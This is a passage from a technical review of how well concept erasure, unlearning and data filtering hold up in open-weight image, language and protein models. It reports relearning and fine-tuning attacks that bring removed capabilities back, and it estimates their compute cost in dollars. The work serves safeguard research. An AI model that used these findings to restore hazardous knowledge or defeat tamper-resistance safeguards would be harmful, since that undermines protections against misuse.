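An experiment with no further training gives better evidence that something remains. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) worked backwards from pictures of erased concepts to find starting noise from which the erased model would reproduce them. They succeeded with all nine erasure methods they tested, and the noise was often about as statistically ordinary as the noise behind permitted pictures. This weakens any claim that the model can no longer produce the concept. The method is less useful to somebody who wants new images, because the search begins with a finished picture.

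For most users, it hardly matters whether the model recovers an erased concept or learns it again, because they can get the pictures they want in seven minutes either way. The distinction matters more to developers, because erasing a concept more thoroughly won't help much if personalisation can train it back in from a handful of examples.

### Defences

Some newer methods simulate later fine-tuning while erasing a concept. Meta-unlearning, by Gao and colleagues (2025), adjusts the weights so that relearning the erased concept damages related harmless concepts, leaving an attacker with a worse model. ResAlign tries to find weights from which fine-tuning doesn't lead back to the harmful content.

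Aladawi and colleagues object that a self-destructing model self-destructs for legitimate users as well as malicious ones. This is a drawback for a developer who wants people to build on the model, since someone whose innocent fine-tuning goes wrong has a good reason to switch to another.

Their own defence, projected gradient unlearning, adds a short hardening stage after a concept has been erased from a model. The developer picks harmless subjects that look like the erased one. For golf balls, these included ping-pong balls, pearls, marbles and eggs. A program records the signals they produce in each layer and finds the main directions along which those signals vary. The developer then runs 100 more training steps, removing from each one any change along these directions. If *g* is the gradient for a layer and *P* projects onto that layer's directions, the developer uses *g* − *gP* in place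 of *g*.

They tested this and meta-unlearning on models erased with ESD-u, again in ten stages. Percentages are the highest share of images in which the classifier recognised the concept.

| | No defence | Projected gradient | Meta-unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | returned at stage 6 (71.4%) | did not return (28.6%) | returned at stage 7 (35.2%) |
| Golf ball | returned at stage 1 (75.0%) | returned at stage 4 (40.0%) | did not return (22.5%) |
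| Time to apply | none | about 6 minutes | about 2 hours |

The paper attributes the difference to how the network stores each concept. A style involves many layers at once, so further training can restore it in many ways, and a simulated attack will miss some of them. An object is concentrated in fewer layers, which leaves fewer ways to restore it that a simulation can anticipate. Two concepts are too few to establish this as a rule.

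The success with Van Gogh is also limited. The classifier recognised his style in about 5 percent of pictures before fine-tuning and 28.6 percent at the peak, which counts as no return only because the threshold was 30 percent. A user who can generate several pictures and keep the best may not care that the rate stayed just below the threshold. The style did return, at the eighth stage, when the developer protected too few or too many directions. The defence made no difference at any setting for golf balls erased with ESD-x.

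The golf ball's return at stage four, in the paper's own results, contradicts Aladawi and colleagues' claim that the projection ensures later fine-tuning "cannot undo the achieved erasure". The projection constrains only the developer's 100 hardening steps. If *r* is a signal lying entirely within the recorded directions, then *Pr* = *r*, so (*g* − *gP*)*r* = *gr* − *gr* = 0. Those steps therefore leave the layer's response to *r* unchanged, which protects the model's ability to draw marbles and pearls. After release, users run their own training, have no reason to apply *P*, and can move the weights in any direction.

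A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. In a simple layer, the gradient from a training example is an error multiplied by the incoming signal, so training on signals within the recorded directions changes the weights only along those directions. The hardening changes lie outside them, so a user who trained only on marbles and pearls would leave the hardening largely intact, at least at first. That might explain why subjects that looked like golf balls protected the model better than tennis balls and footballs, which only belong to the same category. The protection would weaken as the user's images moved outside the recorded directions, and a user who trained on golf balls would have no reason to stay within them.

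This comparison tested both defences against further training on images of other subjects. Neither result shows how long a hardened model would resist a user who has pictures of the erased object and wants to restore it. Liu and Zhang tested that situation on unhardened models.

### Models newer than Stable Diffusion 2.1

There is much less evidence about retraining for newer image models. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) noted that nobody had yet built a systematic or reliable benchmark for how well erasure holds up on Flux, the family of models from Black Forest Labs. Flux has a different network design and text encoder from the early Stable Diffusion models, so UCE's resistance to accidental return may not carry over. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) still used mainly Stable Diffusion 1.4 to save computation, and added only a preliminary study of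 Flux with three concepts: Barack Obama, Van Gogh and Mickey Mouse.

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) erases concepts from large recent models. The method replaces the narrow layer through which text enters the image network with one that separates the text into thousands of features, then disables the features for the unwanted concept. On FLUX, the number of nude images from a standard set of prompts fell from 605 to 153, compared with 173 for UCE. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the success rate of one kind of hostile prompt fell from 58 to 25 percent.

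They describe the edit as persistent, and even non-removable, for users who have the weights. That is true only in that a user can't just remove the new layer, because the model needs something in its place. But the user can copy the old layer back if the original model is public, and can fine-tune the new one even if it isn't. The main experiments used ordinary prompts, and separate robustness tests used hostile ones. Prompts don't change the weights, so these experiments didn't test whether further training brings the concept back, either by accident or on purpose.

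Keeping the erased concepts secret wouldn't add much protection either. In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) identified the erased concepts within seconds by comparing the edited weights with the public originals. Their program identified the complete set correctly in nearly every test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, without generating any images. But it needs the original weights, and anyone who has them can already generate the erased concepts.

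## Language models: unlearned knowledge after further training

The image experiments did not show whether a retrained model recovers what it had lost or learns it again. Researchers can test this more cleanly with language models by retraining a model on some of the facts it had unlearned and then asking about the others. These tests show that standard unlearning methods mostly hide facts rather than remove them. Some newer combinations of methods make the facts much harder to recover, though so far only in small experiments.

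### How RMU works

Most researchers compare new methods with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which appeared in 2024 alongside WMDP, the multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons. Each layer of a language model represents every token (word fragment) as a list of numbers, which the next layer uses as input. RMU retrains the model so that one chosen layer gives every token in a text on the unwanted subject nearly the same random list, which leaves the later layers with nothing useful to work from.

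Let *h*(*t*) be the model's representation of token *t* at that layer, and *h*₀(*t*) the original model's. The developer picks a random direction *u* and a length *c*, then trains the model to minimise

𝔼_forget Σ_*t* ‖*h*(*t*) − *cu*‖² + α 𝔼_retain Σ_*t* ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖².

The first term, averaged over texts on the unwanted subject, pulls their representations towards the random point *cu*. The second, averaged over texts the model should still handle, holds their representations in place. α sets the balance between the two terms.

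This loss doesn't measure whether the facts are still in the weights. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Change Is Damage* that retraining easily reverses RMU because RMU edits only a few middle layers. If undoing the redirection is enough, retraining doesn't have to teach the model any virology.

### Retraining on some of the facts

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) introduced the test that best separates hiding knowledge from removing it. Deeb and Roger chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the dates of twentieth-century events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on some of the facts and tested it on the rest. Relearning the year of the Chernobyl disaster doesn't help a model work out the year of the first Moon landing, so if it then gets the Moon landing right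 as well, that date was probably still in the weights after unlearning.

Retraining brought accuracy on the held-out facts back to 88 percent of its level before unlearning. This slightly overstates the recovery, because some correct multiple-choice answers are guesses. Even so, the result was hard to reconcile with unlearning having removed the facts.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran the same test on Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B. They used 203 questions on hacking, 144 on biology, and a set of dated events. After making the model unlearn all of this material, they retrained it on 80 percent and tested it on the other 20 percent. They allowed up to 100 passes through the hacking and biology material and 30 through the dates, and reported the best accuracy the model reached, averaged over neighbouring passes. This measure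 is generous to the attacker, though a real attacker would also keep the best version.

RMU held up poorly against retraining. It cut accuracy on the hacking questions from 57.6 to 28.7 percent, and retraining brought it back to 54.6. The retrained models had about 91 percent of their original above-chance accuracy on hacking and on dates, and 64 percent on biology. RMU also damaged the models more broadly, lowering their scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, from 65.1 percent to between 45.5 and 56.8.

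### When resistance is really damage

If retraining brings back little, unlearning may have removed the knowledge, had no effect, or left the model too broken to answer questions on any subject.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, found examples of both. They used a dozen methods to unlearn biology and hacking from Llama-3.1-8B, then retrained 11 of the models for five passes on 50 documents from the forbidden material. The table groups the methods by how they changed the model. Perplexity is the exponential of text loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

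| Methods | Share of accuracy lost on forbidden subjects | Perplexity on general text, relative to the original | Points regained by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | under 1% | 1 to 1.7 times | under 1 |
| RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 9 to 54% | 1 to 1.1 times | 6 to 30 |
| Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 55 to 59% | 100 to 1,000 times | 0 to 1 |

After RMU, further training restored 27 points of accuracy, probably nearly all that had been lost. RMU had removed 48 percent of the original accuracy. Models reduced to pure guessing had lost 55 to 59 percent of theirs, which implies that RMU's 48 percent was a loss of 27 to 29 points.

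Gradient ascent, in the last row, runs ordinary training backwards on the forbidden text, making that text less likely. Its result in the last column looks excellent on its own, but the knowledge barely recovered because the model had collapsed. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, gradient ascent did less damage and the retraining went on for much longer. Accuracy on biology then rose from 29 to 69 percent, higher than the original model's 64. Gradient ascent is therefore among the most resistant methods in one paper and among the least resistant in the other.

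Ataee and Triantafillou tested only one attack strength, and they expect a stronger attack to recover more knowledge from every model. Their figures are better for comparing unlearning methods than for judging how long any of them would last.

### Making the change harder to reverse

Xiao and colleagues explain why retraining can undo unlearning by looking at how a model's representations change. Across texts, these representations vary a lot along a few main directions, which reflect features many texts share, such as topic and grammar, and only slightly along thousands of minor directions, which reflect what is particular to each text. Unlearning mostly changed the representations along the main directions. Retraining often reversed more than 90 percent of that change, but much less of the change along the minor directions.

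In their simplified analysis, the share of the change along direction *k* that *T* steps of retraining reverse is roughly

1 − exp(−*a*σ*ₖ*²*T*),

where σ*ₖ*² is the variance along that direction and *a* is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to reverse to the same extent. That alone would not stop a patient attacker, since steps are cheap. The paper therefore adds a second argument, that retraining on some facts carries almost no information about what is particular to the others. The updates along minor directions then point every which way and largely cancel out, however long the retraining lasts. Both arguments treat the network as linear near its starting point, which is doubtful for a long run.

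Minor-component unlearning removes the average representation and the largest principal components before computing the unlearning loss, so training has to act along the minor components. For RMU, the method replaces *h*(*t*) in the first term of the loss with what remains of it after the removal.

A different explanation is that unlearning stops too early, at weights where the model only just fails to answer, so that a small push in almost any direction lets the facts back out. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, suspect this of their own method. BLADE makes the model uncertain about each token of the unwanted text, using the loss

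max(0, τ log *V* − *H*),

where *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, *H* is the entropy of the model's prediction (its uncertainty, which is at most log *V*), and τ is a fraction below one. Once a token is uncertain enough, the loss is zero and training leaves it alone. This spares the rest of the model, but it also means that training never builds in a safety margin.

On TOFU, a benchmark of made-up authors, BLADE did very well against people who can only ask questions. Two manipulative prompts extracted the forgotten answers 2 to 3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent or more for the weakest rival. After the model was retrained for a single pass on the forgotten questions and answers, BLADE's overall score, which combines forgetting with usefulness, fell by 69 percent on average, from a little over 0.8 to about 0.25. Models that had hardly forgotten anything scored about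 the same. The score of PDU, the strongest competitor, fell by 61 percent.

The test had one run per setting. It also used the same questions for retraining and scoring, so some of the recovery must come from retraining teaching the model the answers. The result is discouraging for open weights either way, because the attacks BLADE resists are the ones that matter when a company keeps the model on its own servers.

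Sharpness-aware minimisation tries to supply the missing margin. Fan and colleagues (2025) applied it to unlearning, by looking for weights θ where the unlearning loss *L* stays low even after the worst small change ε:

min_θ max_{‖ε‖ ≤ ρ} *L*(θ + ε).

At each step, the program estimates which weight change of size ρ would most restore the forgotten facts. It applies that change temporarily, computes an update that would make the model forget them again, and applies that update to the original weights.

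Xiao and colleagues compared these defences on Llama-3.1-8B. Several rows of the table below start from MLP Breaking, which trains the layers thought to store most facts until their outputs on unwanted text are at right angles to the original outputs. CIR, which Sondej and Yang published in 2025, removes from each training update the patterns that many texts share. The figures show accuracy on the held-back questions before and after retraining, and guessing scores about 25.

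| Method | Hacking | Biology | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| RMU + minor-component | 28.8 → 53.9 | 28.0 → 48.7 | 30.8 → 54.9 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + sharpness-aware | 26.2 → 28.5 | 25.9 → 31.4 | 26.6 → 36.9 |
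| MLP Breaking + CIR + minor-component | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

The results in the bottom rows are a clear improvement on those from 2024. After as many as 100 passes of further training, the best models still scored close to chance on biology. They also kept most of their general ability, since all three CIR versions of MLP Breaking stayed within 1.3 points of the original model on MMLU.

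CIR accounts for most of the improvement, though. Adding minor-component unlearning to CIR lowered accuracy after retraining by another 3 to 9 points, but adding it to RMU alone made almost no difference on hacking or biology. If changes along the main directions were the whole problem, moving them elsewhere should have helped RMU much more. The paper acknowledges that the resulting weight changes can spill over into the main directions, which may explain why it didn't. In a control experiment, removing the same number of random directions instead of the main ones did not help, which supports the theory behind the smaller gain on top of CIR.

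The paper describes the benefits of sharpness-aware training as inconsistent, and the full results support this. On hacking, it did not help negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to avoid unwanted answers. Accuracy returned to 57.7 percent with sharpness-aware training and 57.1 percent without it. Combining sharpness-aware training with CIR, however, gave the best hacking result in the table.

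The order of the last two rows is weak evidence of a real difference, because a single question is worth two or three points (a fifth of 144 questions is about 29, and a fifth of 203 is about 41). The gap between RMU and the CIR combinations is much larger and appears on all three subjects. Success in removing a few hundred facts may not carry over to removing a whole field such as virology, which is what a developer would want.

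### Rehearsing the attack

Li and colleagues argue that sharpness-aware training prepares a model for one small change, whereas retraining adds up many steps and can leave the protected region altogether. The alternative is to rehearse the retraining itself. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this by minimising

𝔼_*A* [*L*_resist(*A*(θ))] + λ*L*_retain(θ),

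where *A*(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack *A*. The first term is low if the model still fails on the forbidden subject after the attack, and the second is low if the model is still useful before it. TAR's developers reported that its safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues argue that a model that hardly responds to any training could satisfy both terms. It would resist relearning only because it resists all learning, and the second term would not detect this because it is measured only on the model before any attack.

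One obvious repair is to require that the model still behave as before on ordinary text even after the simulated attack. This makes things worse, because ordinary learning also changes how a model behaves, and the requirement penalises that change as if it were damage. Update-matched unlearning avoids this by applying the same simulated weight change Δ to two models, the one being defended, θ, and a frozen copy without the defence, θ₀. It then minimises

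*L*_forget(θ + Δ) + λ KL(*q*_{θ₀+Δ} ‖ *p*_{θ+Δ}).

The second term measures how far the two models' predictions *q* and *p* differ on text the model should still handle. Any ordinary learning in Δ affects both models and cancels out. Li and colleagues also gave candidate models short trials on a new task and released the one that did well.

In an experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, ranking two defences on relearning alone would have favoured the one that made the model worse at learning another task. After plain unlearning, retraining on a tenth of the forgotten answers raised the score on the others to 45.4, and the model could learn to classify news stories with 82.0 percent accuracy. Rehearsal with the old, unchanged reference cut the relearning score to 23.9 but also cut news accuracy to 78.9 percent. Rehearsal with the matched reference gave a relearning score of 25.0 and news accuracy of 85.2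 percent.

The team tested the method on TOFU and on a set of facts about real people. The attacker could retrain on 10 or 30 percent of the forgotten material, and the team reported the highest recovery from any training speed and duration they tried. Update-matched unlearning lowered recovery from the 10 percent share by an average of 28.8 points across three unlearning methods, two models and both sets of facts.

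Recovery can still be large even with the new defence. Qwen3-4B scored 92.2 on questions about made-up authors before unlearning and 14.6 after RMU. Retraining on a tenth of the material, at most four of the set's 40 questions, raised the score to 89.1 without the new defence and 53.0 with it. The defence therefore made recovery partial rather than almost complete, but against an attacker with very little data. All of this ran on a single high-end gaming graphics card.

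Unlearned facts can also return by accident, as erased concepts do in image models. After plain unlearning, Llama-3.2-3B scored 0 percent on the real people. Training it on 1,000 unrelated instructions raised the score to 33 percent, or to 10 percent with the defence. Some of that rise may not be recovered knowledge. Under the benchmark's rules, 33 percent is low enough to stop unlearning, which suggests that guessing would produce that score. If so, a model that scores zero is avoiding the right answers, and the unrelated training may only have ended that avoidance.

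### How small changes to a test alter the verdict

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined TAR and another published defence. They made small changes to the original tests, such as shuffling the training examples, using different random seeds or changing the prompt format. Protection that had looked durable often weakened or disappeared. An attacker can retry with a different seed with almost no extra effort, so surviving one version of an attack is very weak evidence that a defence is durable. Reporting the worst result over several attacks, as Li and colleagues do, partly addresses this problem.

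The choice of facts matters at least as much. In Li and colleagues' tests on TOFU, NPO scored 18.3 before retraining on a tenth of the material and 18.2 after. On Xiao and colleagues' hacking questions, a model unlearned with the same method went from 23.9 percent to 57.1 percent after further training, almost exactly its original score. The attacks differed in length and in how much material they used, but the way the models had learned the facts also differed. A model learns the facts in TOFU in a brief round of fine-tuning shortly before it unlearns them, whereas it learns about hacking from many documents during its original training. Ataee and Triantafillou found that most methods hardly changed a model's internal workings when they unlearned TOFU. They suggest that undoing a brief fine-tuning may not require much change, so success on TOFU is weak evidence that a method can remove knowledge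 spread throughout a model.

NPO's low recovery on the real people may be due to broader damage to the model. Retraining Llama-3.2-3B on a tenth of the facts about them brought back only 8.5 percent, but NPO had already cut the model's accuracy from 89 to 56 percent on facts it was supposed to keep. Xiao and colleagues' measures would detect such damage, but they don't include how well a model learns something new, so the strong results for CIR and its variants could partly reflect a loss of that ability.

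All four of the 2026 papers also limit the attacker to training on all or part of the forgotten material. That is the right restriction for testing whether facts are still in the weights, but someone who wants a model to know virology can also train it on textbooks and research papers.

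## Models trained without the material in the first place

Retraining undoes most unlearning cheaply because much of the knowledge is still in the weights. A model trained without the material has no such knowledge to recover, so anyone who wants the capability has to teach it. This is the strongest technical argument that a removal can last, and data filtering does outlast most changes developers make to a finished model. But where researchers have calculated the cost of teaching the capability, it is less than $100 of computing for anyone who has suitable training material.

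### What filtering withstands

For the main test in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues compared a language model trained on everything with two trained on filtered data, each with 6.9 billion weights. For the first 500 billion tokens, they removed every document with two or more suspect terms from both filtered models' training data, about 8 percent of the total. For the last 50 billion, they kept this rule for one model and used the two-stage filter for the other, whose classifier let harmless documents back in.

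The team attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 documents about the removed subject, making two passes that took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout the run and held up best in all the tests but one. The team stopped at about 10,000 steps, however, so that number isn't a measured breaking point.

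Filtering also kept the capability from returning by accident. When the team fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text instead, the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change, while models protected by circuit breaking, an unlearning method, quickly lost their protection. Filtering therefore keeps people who never wanted the capability out of *N* in the survival formula.

Always picking the longest answer on the original multiple-choice test scores 46 percent, close to the unfiltered model's 50. The team therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models started at chance on it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the published models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*.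 They argue that the measured advantage of filtering depends on how the weights are represented as well as on missing knowledge. Their runs lasted only 293 steps, so the results don't show what happens over 10,000.

O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers to test how well the filtered models use information supplied in a prompt. The models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt that contained the answer. The team notes that a user who can find the right document could also read it without the model. This is somewhat reassuring, but less so if the user needs the model to explain the document.

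Teaching models falsehoods did not improve on filtering. The team had another model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors and mixed the results into the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because they learned how to handle the test from text that merely sounded like biology.

Filtering also seems to work better for some capabilities than for others. In experiments, filtering out toxic text did not consistently make models harder to fine-tune into toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because models learn precise facts from a small number of documents, which a filter can catch, but can produce toxic text without having been trained on any particular documents.

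### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter keeps or drops whole documents, but a model can learn from small scraps of text. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filter individual tokens. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for those abilities and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the most closely related field.

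A small classifier marks each token as medical or not. It uses the words on both sides of the token, because a word like "virus" means different things in a clinic and in a computer manual. In the milder version, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model is never trained to predict them. In the stricter version, a blank placeholder replaces them.

Token filtering damaged knowledge of biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge. The largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. In one answer, a model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

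The paper also reports a 7,000-fold slowdown, which is easy to misread. Suppose that training a filtered model takes an amount of computing *C* and leaves it with a loss *L* on medical text. A series of unfiltered models shows how much computing, *C*₀(*L*), an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss. The slowdown is

*C* / *C*₀(*L*).

At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained with the stricter token filter learns about as much medicine as an ordinary model would with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing. For document filtering, the fraction is about one-thirtieth.

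Such ratios are large partly because loss falls slowly as compute (*C*) grows. If, for illustration, loss were proportional to *C*^(−0.05), a 7,000-fold slowdown would correspond to a medical loss 7,000^0.05 ≈ 1.56 times the ordinary model's, and a 30-fold slowdown to one 1.19 times as high.

The 7,000-fold figure describes training from scratch on filtered data. Anyone restoring a capability to an open-weight model would instead start from the finished weights and train on medical text, the material the filter removed, so the relevant measure for an open-weight release is how much fine-tuning that takes. Rathi and Radford tested this separately by counting how many tokens of medical articles each model needed to match the unfiltered one. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's representation of a subject. At 1.8 billion weights, undoing the stricter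 token filter took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, undoing the milder token filter took 3 times as many, and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many.

### Confining a subject to one part of the network

Every filter misses some hazardous documents and flags some harmless ones. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier was strict enough to catch 98 percent of hazardous documents, only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Their alternative, knowledge localization, leaves the material in the training data but confines what the model learns from it to a small set of reserved weights, which the developer deletes afterwards.

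When the model trains on text labelled as the unwanted subject, the program computes an update for the whole network but applies it only to the weights reserved for that subject. When the model trains on text labelled as safe, the program switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Text without a confident label updates all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

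Reserving weights for a subject can work despite labelling errors because those weights become the part of the network that handles the subject, so unlabelled text on it mostly updates them too. Researchers tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The finished model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

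The team then removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. For any given level of general knowledge, localization left less biology knowledge than filtering did, though it slowed training by about 5 or 6 percent. It was not clearly better at resisting retraining. Retraining the localized model to match an ordinary one took 92 million tokens of biology, the same as with a strict filter that had also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It took 85 million tokens with a filter that dropped only biology, and 13 million with RMU.

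Localization also produces two models from one training run, a complete version that the developer can keep for trusted users and a version with the deletion that it can release. The complete version would have to stay secret, since a leak would make the deletion pointless.

### Training against the subject

Filtering normally throws the removed documents away. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) use some of them to suppress the subject during training. They filtered out medical documents amounting to 20 percent of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining text, they took one step of gradient ascent, which makes the model worse at predicting a text, on the most medical of the discarded documents. Gradient ascent can wreck a finished model, but here ordinary training continues between the ascent steps, which may be why the damage stays mostly within medicine.

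They then fine-tuned each model on medical articles until it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

| Weights | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
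| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression made the removed capability about 20 times as hard to recover as filtering alone did. The trend across sizes is promising, but the researchers weakened the suppression for the largest model to protect its general performance, and they trained each model only once. General performance hardly fell, though biology performance fell somewhat more than it did with filtering alone.

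One side experiment shows that a model's lack of knowledge before an attack can reveal little about how well it will resist the attack. Training software keeps running averages of past updates to decide how far to move each weight. When ordinary training and suppression shared these averages, the model appeared to have far less medical knowledge than when the averages were separate. Nearly all of this difference disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

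Every model eventually matched the unfiltered one. For the largest DETER model, the 2.09 million tokens were 0.01 percent of what it had trained on, and Glarou and Jaggi themselves call these budgets small.

### Protein and genome models

Filtering the training data is the usual safeguard for biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences much as language models learn from text. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model trained on about nine trillion base pairs, left out viruses that can infect human cells. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary, notes that this weakened Evo 2's predictions about human viruses. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins, which had a similar effect and did little harm to the model's other abilities.

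Later work casts doubt on how long the effect of excluding data lasts. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black, Hanke and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on excluded material and improved some of the capabilities its developers had tried to limit. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that excluded knowledge can return rapidly in some cases, and that current filtering may not be particularly effective. But nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so the fine-tuning study can't show how much of the lost ability came back.

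In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and several other institutions compared models trained with and without viral proteins. They trained both kinds at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. The filtered models, which saw no viral proteins, were worse than the unfiltered ones at predictions about viruses and about as good at most other predictions. The effect grew with model size. On one kind of prediction, scaling up improved the filtered models 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones for viral proteins, and 99 percent as much for other proteins.

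Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins almost entirely restored the lost performance. The case that needed the most compute, a model with 3 billion weights, took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). The figure is a range because the team tested the model only at intervals. Fine-tuning slightly reduced performance on non-viral proteins, but this loss was far smaller than the gain on viral ones.

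Training on permitted data also recovered some capability, unlike in the Wikipedia test in *Deep Ignorance*. After fine-tuning on non-viral measurements, the filtered 3-billion-weight model closed 63 percent of its original gap with the unfiltered model on one set of viral tests and 33 percent on another. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. Much of the gain was probably general skill at the task, though that may not matter to a user who only cares what the model can now do.

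### Turning computing into dollars

Converting 24 exaFLOPs into money takes three more numbers. The processor that Maiwald and colleagues assume, an Nvidia H100, can perform at most 989 × 10¹² operations per second. They assume that training uses 34 percent of this capacity and that renting the processor costs $4 an hour. The time needed is

24 × 10¹⁸ / (0.34 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 71,400 seconds,

or about 19.8 hours, which costs about $79. The lower end of the range gives $47. The original training of the same model, at the same rates, would have cost roughly $19,000.

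Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $50, based on its reported running time. An independent calculation gives a similar figure. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so 6.9 billion weights and 305 million tokens need about 12.6 exaFLOPs. This takes a little over ten hours on one processor, or $52 at the $5 an hour they assume for a newer chip. They describe this as the cost of reversing the safeguard, which slightly overstates the result, because O'Brien and colleagues reported resistance over the run rather than a full recovery of the capability at the end.

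The same six-operations rule gives rough prices for the smaller language models, at $4 an hour.

| Source and removal | Weights | What the model had to match | Tokens on the subject | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maiwald and colleagues, filtering | 3 billion | Prediction of hidden parts of viral proteins | 0.8–1.3 billion | $47–79 |
| Maiwald and colleagues, filtering | 3 billion | Prediction of the effects of mutations | 0.3–0.4 billion | $16–23 |
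| O'Brien and colleagues, filtering | 6.9 billion | Nothing (length of the attack) | 305 million | about $50 |
| Shilov and colleagues, localization | 254 million | Text loss on Wikipedia biology | 92 million | about $1 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering | 1.03 billion | Text loss on medical articles | 0.10 million | $0.002 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, DETER | 1.03 billion | Text loss on medical articles | 2.09 million | $0.04 |

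DETER's 20-fold improvement therefore raises the price from a fifth of a cent to about four cents.

These prices cover one successful run and exclude failed attempts, labor and the search for data. Ten attempts at the most expensive restoration in the table would still cost less than $800.

Larger models cost more to retrain. If the number of tokens stayed the same, a model with 300 billion weights would cost 100 times as much as one with 3 billion, or up to about $8,000. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. A cost of $8,000 might deter a hobbyist, but a small company could pay it, and so could the 2,000 users in the earlier example who each gave $5. The estimate is a long extrapolation from small models, and Maiwald and colleagues tested only full fine-tuning, so a cheaper method may exist.

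### Why the measurements disagree

Undoing a filter took 0.10 million tokens in one experiment and 85 to 92 million in another, even though the second used a smaller model. Much of the difference probably comes from the baseline each filtered model had to match. In the second experiment, Shilov and colleagues compared their filtered models with one trained on Wikipedia's biology articles, about 137 million tokens. A filtered model could catch up only by learning what such articles contain, which took roughly two-thirds as much text as the filter had removed.

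Glarou and Jaggi compared their models with a reference model trained on educational web pages, then tested them all on medical journal articles. The attacker fine-tuned on articles from the same collection as the test, an advantage the reference model did not have. A filtered model could therefore catch up partly by learning the vocabulary and style of journal articles, with little gain in medical knowledge. Their results are consistent with this, since DETER still did worse on medical questions than filtering alone when they continued fine-tuning well past the point where the models matched on text loss.

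The results for RMU also seem to conflict. Rathi and Radford found it easier to undo than document filtering, whereas in the DETER experiments undoing it took about 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing filtering. But Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model whose training data they had already filtered, so their figure measures what RMU adds to filtering. In the other language-model experiments, RMU alone was much weaker than filtering.

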